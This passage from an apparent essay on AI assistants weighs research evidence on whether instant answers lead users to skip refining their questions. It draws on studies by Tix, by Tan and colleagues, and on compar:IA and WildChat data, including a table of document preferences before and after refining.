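In these records, faster answers are associated with slightly more follow-up questions. Instant answers may still stop people from refining their questions, because the questions they skip may mostly be ones they would have asked before getting an answer. A manager who used to consider why she needed the trends may now skip that step and then send two follow-ups about the wrong list.

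When a colleague took three days to do an analysis, the manager had time to think. She also had a reason to be clear about what she wanted, because the work used up the colleague's hours, and the colleague could come back with a question. A 20-second delay restores only a little of that time. An assistant that asks what the trends are for does part of the colleague's job and, going by Tix's survey, may get the manager to think even if it is otherwise fast.

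Delay could even make people less likely to refine their questions. Tan and colleagues found that people thought answers were more thoughtful when they waited longer for the first word, though the same model wrote them all. A manager who takes a slow answer for a careful one has less reason to ask which baseline it used. Votes on compar:IA make this less worrying, because answers that took longer to write won no more often. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, while congestion on compar:IA slowed the whole answer.

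Visitors to compar:IA judged instant answers more harshly, but they didn't ask detectably more second questions. Distrust might still lead people who use a single assistant to check answers more carefully, because they can't vote for another answer instead, as compar:IA visitors could.

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured whether people had settled on a criterion, a period or a baseline. A follow-up message could refine the request ("Now compare it with the plan") or change the subject ("Write me a birthday poem"). The number of follow-ups can also fall because the assistant picked the right baseline at once and the manager has less to correct.

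The claim that people ask fewer questions than before also needs a baseline, and none of these studies measured how often employees went back to their managers with questions before they had AI assistants. Many may have guessed then too, particularly if the manager was busy. The waits in the data are also too short to represent the old way of working, since the longest lasted minutes and a colleague's analysis could take days.

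It is still plausible that people skip some questions when they get a finished list right away, especially if the list looks complete. But the evidence so far doesn't show that speed is the cause. It seems at least as likely that people skip questions because nobody asks them what the list is for, and developers can address that without making the assistant slower.

### Finding out from a first answer

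Some people only work out what they meant when they see an answer that doesn't match it. The manager may realise that she cares about the plan as soon as she sees a list that ignores it. An instant answer leaves her time to ask again before the meeting, whereas after a three-day wait she might have had to use whatever she got. Taylor also studied people who searched on their own and described them as negotiating with the whole information system, so he thought a question could also develop without a librarian.

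The researchers studied by Wen and colleagues rewrote their questions after disappointing answers, usually adding information, but they knew their subject well enough to see that the answers fell short. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people sent an average of about two new prompts per task, so many of them didn't stop at the first answer.

Tix's main study offers some indirect evidence on this view as well. After comparing the two documents, people could give up to three further instructions for each one and then compare them again. They did this for 36 of the 71 pairs. The last column leaves out people without a preference:

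| Comparison | Preferred the document based on answers | Preferred the other document | No preference | Share preferring the document based on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, before refining | 41 | 25 | 5 | 62% |
| Overall, after refining | 18 | 13 | 5 | 58% |
| More useful, before refining | 40 | 22 | 9 | 65% |
| More useful, after refining | 13 | 12 | 11 | 52% |

After the documents were refined, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The document written without the answers was judged almost as useful as the one written with them, which is what we would expect if people can fix a quick draft by reacting to it. But the share of overall preferences for each document hardly changed, and much of the loss of significance comes from having half as many comparisons.

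People chose whether to refine their documents, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. As Tix points out, everyone had already answered the three questions, so they could use what they had learned to improve the other draft. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing a draft from the benefit of answering the questions. A cleaner test would give one group a draft without asking it any questions, let the group revise it, and compare the result with the first draft of a group that had answered questions.

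The results also varied with the model and the person. With GPT-4, people still preferred the document based on their answers after refining, while with GPT-3.5 they preferred the one written without them. Regular AI users also tended to prefer the document written without their answers after refining. They may already be good at correcting a first draft, but there were too few of them in the study to be confident about this.

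A quick first answer can help people refine their question only if they react to it. On compar:IA, fewer than a quarter of visitors asked a second question, and in WildChat people sent another message after only 17.6% of first replies. Many of the others probably got what they wanted or started a new conversation. But some may have accepted an answer to a question they hadn't quite meant to ask, and these records can't show how many.

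Seeing two answers may help people notice how they differ. In Tix's pilot study, participants rated one document before they saw the other, and several said they would have rated the first lower if they had seen the second earlier. In the main study, 51 of the 65 participants said they liked having two documents to choose from. Tix didn't test whether the choice led to better documents. Her documents also differed in whether they used participants' answers, while two sales lists could differ only in the baseline.
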